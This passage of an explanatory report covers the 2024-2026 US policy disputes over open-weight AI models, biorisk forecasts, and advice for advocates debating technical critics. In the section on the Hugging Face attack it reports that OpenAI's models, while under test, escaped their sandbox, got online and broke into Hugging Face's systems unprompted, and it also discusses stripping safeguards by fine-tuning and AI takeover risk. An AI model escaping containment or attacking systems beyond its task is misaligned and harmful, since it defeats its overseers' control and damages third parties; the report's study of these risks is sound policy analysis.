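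That is a reason for some caution about the same professions' forecasts of real attacks. For the largest collection of these forecasts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

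| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Language models reach several stated capabilities | 1.5% |
| The same capabilities, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

One of the stated capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The experts estimated that capable models would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, and that the two protective measures together would remove 1.1 of those points.

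The estimated 1.1-point reduction is for the measures combined, so it doesn't show how much keeping weights private would contribute. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen every order, whichever model the customer has used, so screening would also work against users of open models. Supporters of restrictions can argue that experts believe in safeguards, which are easy to remove from open-weight models. Opponents can answer that screening might account for most of the reduction.

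The survey also took place before the laboratory trial. The experts had to judge how much danger follows from a model's performance on tests, and the trial showed that a model can do very well on tests without helping novices much in practice. Some experts might now give a figure below 1.5 percent.

A more alarming estimate concerns open weights specifically. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, suggests that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had that ability. Most of those deaths would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people:

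30,000,000 × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year

The author puts the added chance at "somewhat more than" 0.1 percent. That chance would have to be about 0.33 percent for pandemics of that size alone to account for 100,000 deaths. The author admits that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many reasonably competent terrorists there are.

The size of the epidemic matters just as much. If the 1.2 points of added annual risk in the experts' survey came from epidemics that each killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 1,200 deaths a year. If the epidemics were as bad as COVID-19, it would be 360,000. 1a3orn had compared the benefits of open models with the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people, whereas the biosecurity specialists were thinking of pandemics. Two people who agree on how likely an attack is could therefore disagree strongly about whether to publish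 a model.

### What newer models leave unsettled

A search found no repeat of the laboratory trial with models from 2026. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months on general measures, so open models about as capable as those in the trial have probably been downloadable for some time. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about those older models, but much less informative about current open models. Nobody seems to have measured how far open models lag closed ones in biology.

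AI agents may also change what a novice needs to know. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects that people will soon put biological questions to agents, which will choose and run specialised design tools for them. Most of those tools are open-source and have no safeguards. With such an agent, a beginner could use them without learning the software, although somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

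People with laboratory skills may be a greater concern than beginners. In OpenAI's experiment, the biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, though this may be partly because only the biologists had the version that answered everything. But if models are most useful to people with laboratory skills, a trial with novices would miss the greatest danger, and the number of skilled people who want to cause mass harm would matter more than the number of beginners.

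## How did researchers, companies and politicians divide when restrictions were proposed?

In two American disputes over open weights, in 2024 and 2026, most of the people and companies who took a public position opposed restrictions. In August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of its safety-testing programme. A third dispute, over California's SB 1047, was about AI safety rules in general, but open weights became one of the main points of disagreement. Disputes like these show better than surveys how people act when a rule could affect them, but they are weaker evidence of how common each view is, because the participants chose to take part.

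### Who answered the government's questions in 2024

In February 2024, the US agency NTIA asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights. It posed 52 questions and allowed about five weeks for replies. Five months after asking, it decided against restricting open weights.

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) counted 326 distinct comments. Individuals sent 241 of them (74 percent), and companies, research groups, charities and trade associations sent nearly all the rest. A third of the individuals (81) commented anonymously, though some mentioned a profession, such as artist, teacher or systems engineer.

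Most commenters answered only one or two questions. Databricks, a data-processing company, was one of the few to answer all 52. A few people sent in tweets or artwork. Most named commenters had a direct stake in the subject, and very few consumers took part. NTIA's head had announced the consultation at one Washington policy organisation and promoted it at another six days before the deadline. Aaronson found no evidence of wider outreach but says there may have been some.

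Most of the comments supported open models, often while acknowledging risks. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, by contrast, 47 percent of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23 percent supported it. (Aaronson quotes the full poll question. Voters read an argument from each side, but the question defined open-source models by their public code and never mentioned weights.)

The two results are compatible if supporters were keener to write in. Suppose the public was split as in the poll, and supporters were ten times as likely as opponents to comment. Among comments that took a side, the share in favour would be

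(10 × 23) / (10 × 23 + 47) ≈ 83 percent

Organisations tended to argue for what suited them. OpenAI wrote that it believed in open release, but that keeping some models closed had let it deal with risks it discovered after launch. Engine, which campaigns for policies that help startups, argued that open weights help small firms compete.

NTIA never published a summary of the comments, so nobody outside the agency can tell how much they influenced its conclusion. But Aaronson's complaint that NTIA did not respond to them is slightly too harsh. NTIA's chapter on misuse quotes at least one, the Johns Hopkins warning about a biological model, and the agency's head said in March that it had already learned to focus on marginal risk.

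### Academics on both sides of SB 1047

Later in 2024, academics took opposite sides on SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter supporting it. Academics at the University of California and elsewhere signed one against it, warning that it would discourage companies from releasing the open models that university researchers use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

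Neither group could plausibly accuse the other of knowing nothing about machine learning. They were concerned about different effects of the same bill. A researcher could believe both that the largest models need safety checks and that the bill would leave universities with fewer models to study. Technical knowledge would help the researcher estimate each effect, but it wouldn't settle which mattered more.

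### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

The 2026 dispute began in mid-July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It matched or beat the leading American models on some benchmarks. But *The Decoder*'s "US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions" notes that it was far behind them on cybersecurity tests.

The Trump administration was soon considering restrictions, according to an Axios report cited in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026). One option was to add Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively bar them from operating in the United States without a licence. Another was to hold American companies accountable for the risks of any Chinese models they hosted.

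Dean Ball, who had helped write an SB 1047 poll as a sceptic of AI regulation, was by then working for OpenAI. He called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and argued that they discourage investment in AI, so the state would eventually have to provide AI as a public service. But he also wrote that he might be fine with open release at Kimi K3's level of marginal risk, so his main objection was economic. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Kimi K3 shook investors' confidence in America's lead, but this doesn't show that spending on AI fell.

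The following week, officials accused Moonshot of theft, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the company had illegally acquired advanced Nvidia chips and improperly used distillation to copy American models. These accusations are about how Moonshot made Kimi K3 and would be just as serious if it had kept the weights private. Ball doubted that distillation could explain how good the model was.

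### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI was testing the models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models escaped, got online and used a previously unknown method to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not know about it for several days.

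Anthropic's Fable 5 was the closed model that hampered Hugging Face's investigation, because its guardrails failed to recognize that the company was defending itself. Hugging Face replaced it with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack "very quickly" (interview republished in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). Perrigo writes that the open model also allowed Hugging Face to detect the intrusion, but Jernite describes using it only for the response.

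Supporters of open weights saw the incident as proof that defenders need them. Nvidia wrote that defenders who can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most". In addition, the models that carried out the attack were closed and controlled by one of the world's leading AI companies.

AI safety advocates had long expected such a warning, and many people feared worse attacks once open models caught up, probably within months.

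Both readings have some merit. The attack makes it easier to believe that a capable model could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and Hugging Face's experience with Fable 5 shows how safeguards can obstruct the wrong person. But a closed provider could also address that problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted model. Anthropic had already tried something similar in April, when it offered its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This helps only the organisations a provider has approved, though, and an unapproved victim may not have time to apply.

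Closed models carried out the attack on Hugging Face and an open model helped limit the damage, so in that respect the incident supports open release. But the people who saw it as a warning were worried about what open models would enable several months later, and this one attack can't show how much damage they would enable by then.

### The letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Microsoft organised it, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Two days earlier, a group of startups called the Little Tech Association had sent the White House its own letter. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, 179 startups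 backed that letter, but the number was more than 200 according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

The July letter, which IT-Online printed in full, is less one-sided than its title suggests. The signatories make the usual case about cost, competition and control, but they also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are about as good. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

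The signatories and their critics agree that nobody can take weights back once they are released, but they disagree about what to do about it. Calling restrictions "premature" avoids the question of what evidence would justify them.

They also compare open weights to open-source software, which they believe has shown that openness can be more secure than secrecy. In Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentator objects that people can only test a model's weights, not read them line by line as programmers read source code. That leaves the plausible but weaker argument that open models are safer because more people can test them.

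Another difference is that users of ordinary software have a good reason to install a correction, since it protects them, whereas a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with cyberattacks has every reason to keep the old version.

Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and there were more than 270 within two weeks of publication. Amazon, OpenAI and Google joined after the launch, but Anthropic did not. There were fewer independent opinions than signatories, because the original 25 included both the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, and the two investment firms that led its founding, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

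A company's signature also doesn't show what its staff believe or everything the company wants. OpenAI signed within about ten days of Ball's post calling open models ungovernable. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Such lobbying by OpenAI wouldn't strictly contradict the letter, which doesn't mention China and accepts targeted action against unlawful copying, but the list of signatories alone would mislead a reader about OpenAI's position.

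In a statement published on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wanted governments to test all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability before release. He wrote that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

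The same test could still affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model failed, its provider might release it with added monitoring or only to trusted customers. If an open model failed, its developer would have to change the model itself or keep the weights private. Amodei's supporters can reply that this reflects a real difference in risk, while his opponents can argue that, for the most capable models, it would come close to the ban he says he doesn't want.

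### The decision of 4 August

The White House was already preparing a testing programme. In June, Donald Trump had signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials privately explained the rules to companies, including that open-weight models would not be tested, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. Bloomberg's report in the Straits Times adds that the exemption covered Chinese models.

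Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rules apply only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Officials included an explicit assurance that nothing in the rules restricts open models after release, but they did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The government didn't publish the rules, which were still secret when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed them in mid-October. The public therefore knows about the exemption from unnamed people who knew about the meetings, although several major news organisations reported the same thing.

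The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the time that they were considering extending the programme to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that an open model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

*Победа открытых весов*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, attributes the decision to the letter. The letter may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove it. Officials had spent two months on the rules, according to Fortune (2026), and the letter appeared only 11 days before the meeting. A voluntary programme was also a poor way to control Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of open models. It "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*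 (2026). The administration also opposed regulation more generally. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

The government chose to test closed models, which was the wrong choice if the main danger of open weights is that nobody can recall them. The choice is easier to defend on the grounds that the best closed models were more capable than the best open ones, and that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

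On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They argued that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look more predictable. Many signatories of the July letter shared their concern about competition from China, but it led the senators to ask for clearer rules instead of fewer.

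### Accusations of self-interest

All summer, people in the dispute accused their opponents of being financially motivated. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied to Ball that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". When the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the most prominent companies absent from it, would gain the most from a crackdown. AI Central similarly argues that Amodei's proposals for chip controls and action against distillation would protect the money that companies like his spend on training.

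The letter's supporters had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services. Palantir's chief executive complained in July about the cost of closed models, and his company announced that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for government agencies. Many startups would have to pay far more for AI if cheap Chinese models disappeared.

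Dellinger distrusts almost everyone involved. He thinks Ball's real worry is OpenAI's income, and that Sacks cares less about open models than about stopping regulation. He adds that Sacks reportedly has nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

An accusation like this dismisses an argument because of its motive if it is made instead of answering the argument. Dellinger comes close to doing this with Ball. He mocks Ball's fear of publicly provided AI, which at least replies to part of the argument, but he never discusses whether open models would reduce investment.

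Krikorian (2026) is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, he cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about 4 percent of the money, so closed companies have plenty to protect. He writes that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap, though he says this is "not evidence of a conspiracy".

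Even this milder claim doesn't fit the history very well. Krikorian himself mentions that Amodei warned Congress about open-source AI three years earlier, and the biosecurity specialists who argued against publishing weights in 2023 weren't selling closed models.

His best argument is that a closed provider can cut off only its own customers, and many of the people it worries about were never customers. They can use open models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or France's Mistral, most of which are outside the US government's reach. Advocates of American restrictions need an answer to this, whatever Mozilla stands to gain. One possible answer is that restrictions could still make a difference if American companies were about to publish a model more dangerous than any already available.

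### What a motive does and doesn't show

Motive matters most when readers have to take someone's word for a claim. Suppose a company warns that a rival's open model is dangerous but publishes no evidence. The likelihood ratio from the previous section compares how often the company would give that warning if the model were dangerous with how often it would if the model were harmless.

Suppose the company would warn people about 95 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones, because both kinds take away its customers. A warning is then about 1.06 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to about 51 percent after hearing the warning.

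A specialist with nothing to gain might warn about 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones. Because she is four times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a harmless one, the same warning from her should raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 50 to 80 percent.

In this invented case, the company's motive makes its warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the model any safer. A reader who thinks "they would say that" should still put the chance that the model is dangerous near 50 percent. Lowering it to 20 percent would make sense only if the company were more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones.

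A company's motives matter less when it publishes evidence that other people can check. Readers wary of Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, for example, can compare it with tests of other open models by Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models. Independent testers are still necessary, because a company chooses which of its own results to publish.

People are more convincing when they argue against their own interests, but it can be hard to tell when they are. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed a letter defending open ones, but both also publish open models, and signing required little of them. Amodei's tests would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, but a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one.

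In November, critics gained a personal reason to distrust Huang, the letter's best-known supporter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, that he resigned on 12 November, and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Congress had an obvious reason to look into Nvidia's chip sales to China, but whether open models help defenders is a separate question that can be investigated without trusting Huang.

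### Warnings from Congress

On 20 November two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the models to equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). American phone carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it took years and cost billions of dollars. The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary security evaluations don't detect.

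In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a commentary for the national security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) called the section on risks "a bit handwavy". He argued that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect, and that companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees investigated, had told them that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren took the danger of dependence on China more seriously, and agreed that the United States should develop its own open-weight models.

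He rejected one of the politicians' arguments because he found it vague, and accepted another without asking whether they had ever trained a model, so he did not dismiss them for lacking expertise. One commentator's response can't show how engineers in general received the report.

The warning seems to have had some effect on business even without proof of a technical flaw. Anysphere, which built a Cursor coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Ball had predicted a similar effect in July, writing that officials wouldn't need a ban because a warning about possible backdoors would scare off regulated companies. But Anysphere may have had another reason, since SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, had bought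 it in August.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. They did not oppose open weights in general, and recommended a national programme to develop American open-weight models with public computing power. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

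The worry about companies depending on China is different from the biosecurity specialists' worry about terrorists. A good American open-weight model would reduce that dependence, but a terrorist could download it as easily as a Chinese one.

### The position in December 2026

By the start of December, the federal government had not restricted the publication of weights. It had taken narrower measures, including an order that banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems and a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that officials were also considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. That would discourage their use without banning them.

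Discouraging the use of open-weight models could be difficult. In August, these models, most of them Chinese, handled 60 percent of American use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. That figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Even a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, so the senators who asked for permanent testing in August will have more influence from January. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was already rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, along with audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues describe no changes specifically about open weights. Congress could therefore pass stricter rules for AI companies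 without deciding what a developer must do before publishing a model's weights.

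## How can advocates argue productively with technical critics?

Researchers have tested very little of the advice on arguing with technical critics, and no study appears to have measured whether any of it changes what engineers or AI researchers think about publishing weights. The closest evidence is about AI risk in general, and comes mainly from about 28 machine-learning researchers who rated eight introductions to AI safety and from one doctoral student's account of 100 to 200 conversations with academics. Both suggest starting with a concrete technical problem and leaving extinction until later. Much of the other advice, such as making narrow claims, is untested but may still be worth following because it makes an argument easier to check, even if it persuades nobody.

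### What researchers liked to read

Vael Gates, who conducted the 97 interviews described earlier, and Collin Burns invited randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gives this order of preference, based on all three ratings:

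1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, a talk about the interviews with AI researchers
3. Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*
4. John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment*
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
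8. Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*

In their written comments, researchers often wanted to hear from people in their own field and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. According to Gates and Burns, the three lowest-ranked introductions are popular among effective altruists, so an advocate's own favourite may be a poor choice to send to a critic.

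The exact order isn't reliable. On the question of how much people liked each introduction, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter tested the difference:

t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06

If researchers liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time. This calculation treats the scores as coming from separate groups, but the same people gave both. If their two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, t would be 1.5, still below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

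Everyone also received the introductions in the same order, in a programme of about three and a half hours. The researchers had been through six other introductions before Gates's talk, which may have affected how they rated it. They could see the authors' names, so they may partly have been rating reputations. Gates thinks reputation matters but lacked the money and access to test this by swapping the names. Gates's own high placing is a partial exception, since Gates is not an AI researcher, although the talk was about AI researchers' opinions.

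More importantly, the ratings don't measure persuasion. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could enjoy them and agree with them entirely without changing their opinion of AI risk. Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the introductions had changed the researchers' minds. Their results suggest what researchers will read willingly. None of the eight introductions was chosen to make a case about open weights.

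### One student's conversations

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes conversations from his master's degree and doctorate, many of them in Tübingen, Germany. He counts everything from short chats to invited talks. Most of the people he spoke to were doctoral students, and he met many of them while presenting a poster at two events, which about 150 and 200 doctoral students attended.

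Hobbhahn found that people took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. He understood why, because he is sceptical himself when somebody claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation and he can't think how it would happen. He had more success when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a model. Many of these conversations still reached existential risk after about half an hour.

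One AI safety advocate at first tried to convince people, and most conversations felt like failures because hardly anyone changes their life after one talk. Trying to convince them also made him less willing to consider criticism. Later he explained why some people work on AI safety and let his listeners decide what they thought. He also learned to send academics papers instead of blog posts, which they tended not to take seriously. The papers didn't have to be peer-reviewed.

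Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they rarely changed what they did. Some preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety work.

These lessons come from one person's memory of many conversations, not a systematic comparison of approaches. People who stop at a poster about AI safety are probably more curious than those who walk past. Hobbhahn also says the conversations became easier over the years, possibly because his explanation improved, he became more senior, AI became more impressive, or he lowered his standards.

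The advice may not suit other audiences either. In a later note, Hobbhahn wrote that he had since talked mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who seemed much more receptive. He wrote that the idea of building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it was "quite intuitively scary" to them.

Most academics he met thought deliberate misuse was a much bigger problem than unintended side effects, which many had never considered. The usual case against releasing a model's weights is about misuse, so an advocate can start with a concern that many technical critics already find plausible.

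### Predicting who will listen

An advocate with limited time might want to know which researchers are worth approaching. Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* describes more than 40 hours spent on this question using the interview data, with mostly disappointing results. Almost no one seemed to worry about very capable AI without expecting it at some point. But neither that expectation nor agreement with the risk arguments predicted whether a conversation would have a lasting effect.

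The best predictor of a lasting effect was a reported change of mind at the end of the interview. Among 50 people, the correlation was 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A reported change of mind can help an advocate decide whom to contact again, but not whom to approach in the first place.

Gates also found that specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, were more sympathetic than those in computer vision, but warned against trusting the analysis by subfield. Seniority does not reliably predict sympathy either. Hobbhahn found professors the most dismissive, but talked to only a handful. In Gates's larger and mostly random sample, age made little difference.

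Gates and Hobbhahn both advise advocates to offer people concrete problems close to what they already work on. Gates reached this conclusion after asking researchers whether they would work on alignment. Many seemed to consider whether it would fit into their existing research. For open weights, an advocate might ask an engineer who fine-tunes models to measure how much training it takes to remove a new safeguard.

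### How well supported is the advice?

| Practice | Support |
|---|---|
| Begin with a technical problem and leave extinction until later | Tested for what researchers like, not for what persuades them; repeated experience |
| Send material by machine-learning researchers | Tested in the same limited way; repeated experience |
| Explain without pressing for agreement | Repeated experience |
| Suggest problems close to the critic's own work | Repeated experience, including Gates's interviews |
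| Say what evidence would change your mind | Tried in the eight-week forecasting debate, where opinions moved little; no comparison group |
| Write with critics | Experience in other fields, with mixed results |
| State the claim narrowly | Plausible |
| Grant the benefits of openness | Plausible |
| Name the capability at which the argument begins to apply | Plausible |
| Compare the model with existing tools | Plausible as persuasion, and necessary for showing marginal risk |
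| Have a specialist check technical claims | Plausible |

None of this support comes from experiments on open weights. The justification for the practices graded as plausible is instead that they help both people find the premise they disagree about.

### Making the argument easier to check

A narrow claim gives a critic less to object to. In December 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests in the documentation. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and that DeepSeek might have tested it without publishing the results. His main point was that developers should test such models before releasing the weights, because they can't take them back. He also thought the case strengthened the arguments for chip export controls and international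 agreements on AI safety. Showing that v3.2 is harmless would be a good reply to the claim that open-weight models are dangerous, but it doesn't answer Hashim's main point, because he already said the model was probably harmless.

Acknowledging the benefits of openness shows a critic that the advocate has considered them, and it saves time because the critic would probably raise them anyway. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example for each side. Anthropic could detect and ban users who were misusing Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. But Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help.

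Naming the capability that would make a release unacceptable also helps. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the forum post with the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, does this in unusual detail. The author thinks open release will probably do more harm than good once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The same would probably be true of a model that greatly accelerates research on new biological weapons.

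The estimated deaths come from models below that level that can still help amateurs make biological weapons, so the author does not call their release safe. The author thinks the benefits probably outweigh these deaths, because public weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make society more aware of what AI can do. That could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the author puts at roughly 30 percent. The author therefore advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against such releases, but does not advocate for them either.

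The author says that accepting the estimated deaths from release probably wouldn't make sense if future risks were going to be handled well. A critic who agrees with the estimate but thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched should therefore be more opposed to release than the author is, unless openness has other benefits large enough to outweigh the deaths.

Because the post sets out its assumptions, readers can challenge them individually. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which would reduce the benefit to research. The author agreed that this was uncertain, and anyone could investigate it by counting how often each model appears in safety papers. But careful reasoning doesn't prevent every dismissal. Another commenter, who described their background as technical but not in AI, called much AI safety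 work "self-serving nonsense" and pointed to employees' shares in AI companies.

Technical critics asked what the model in the 2023 pandemic exercise added to existing tools, as the exercise had no group using only the internet. Comparing a model with those tools answers that question. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) shows how a developer can do this. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company tested them against other open-weight models, hired four outside organisations to look for problems and fine-tuned the models to try to draw out their worst behaviour. It also considered whether the models' ease of use could make an existing harmful ability more accessible. Advocates can't usually run such tests, but they can name the best alternative already available and explain what the new model adds.

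An advocate who says what evidence would change her mind shows the critic how to persuade her. A virologist, for example, could say she would stop arguing that open models help novices if a laboratory trial of the best ones found no benefit, provided the trial had enough participants to detect a doubling in the novices' success rate. This commits her before the result is known and gives her a reason to ask what result would change the critic's mind.

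Finally, a specialist can catch mistakes that give critics an easy reason to stop listening. Hobbhahn claimed in 2022 that language models already had access to millions of machines and could act on them. When a reader asked for a source, he pointed to two projects but conceded that the claim was "probably an overstatement". The best person to check a claim is someone who does the work it describes, so a claim about removing safeguards should go to someone who has removed them.

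### An invented exchange

The following conversation and its numbers are invented. It concerns Lockpick, the imaginary model from the first section that finds and exploits flaws in hospital booking software. Lockpick's developer plans to publish its weights. Ruth, who runs a hospital's admissions department, wants the developer to wait three months so that hospitals can repair their systems. Daniel, an engineer who builds products with open models, tells her, "You have never trained a model."

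Suppose Ruth answers that Geoffrey Hinton has trained plenty of models and is worried about AI. Daniel can reply that Yann LeCun has trained plenty too and isn't worried. They are now comparing famous scientists, neither of whom has said anything about Lockpick. Ruth also wouldn't help her case by pointing out that Daniel's company depends on free models. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether hospitals are in danger.

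Suppose instead that she says, "No, I haven't, so I'm relying on a published test. Lockpick broke into our booking software in 14 of 20 attempts, and the best model people can already download managed 3. Is there something wrong with those numbers?"

Daniel reads the test and notices that Lockpick had ten hours for each attempt, while the older model had one. He says the comparison is unfair, and Ruth agrees. She offers to drop her request if the older model gets close to 14 with ten hours per attempt. Daniel says he will accept that Lockpick adds a real danger if the older model still fails most attempts.

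They now have a question that a tester can answer, and Daniel's experience has improved it. If the older model succeeds 12 times, Lockpick adds little to what criminals can already do, and Ruth should withdraw her request. If it succeeds 4 times, Daniel could still argue that a delay would do more harm than good, but that would depend on how quickly hospitals can repair their software, which Ruth probably knows more about than he does.

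Her second reply worked better because she ignored the insult in Daniel's remark and answered his reasonable question about how she knew what Lockpick could do.

### Writing with critics

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is a collaboration between people with different positions on open weights. It first appeared in September 2025, and a journal published it in March 2026. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, and two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm commissioned a poll on the bill. The other authors include Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Rishi Bommasani, who helped develop the test for marginal risk.

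The paper credits open weights with enabling wider research and spreading power, but acknowledges the risks of tampering and irreversible release. It then sets out 16 unsolved technical problems, such as how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and how to trace modified copies.

Both advocates and critics can find useful results in the research. Some studies found that filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, which suggests that safer open models are possible. Another found that a version of this method didn't work for gpt-oss. Even if a safeguard withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attacker might be able to run those steps in minutes for tens of dollars.

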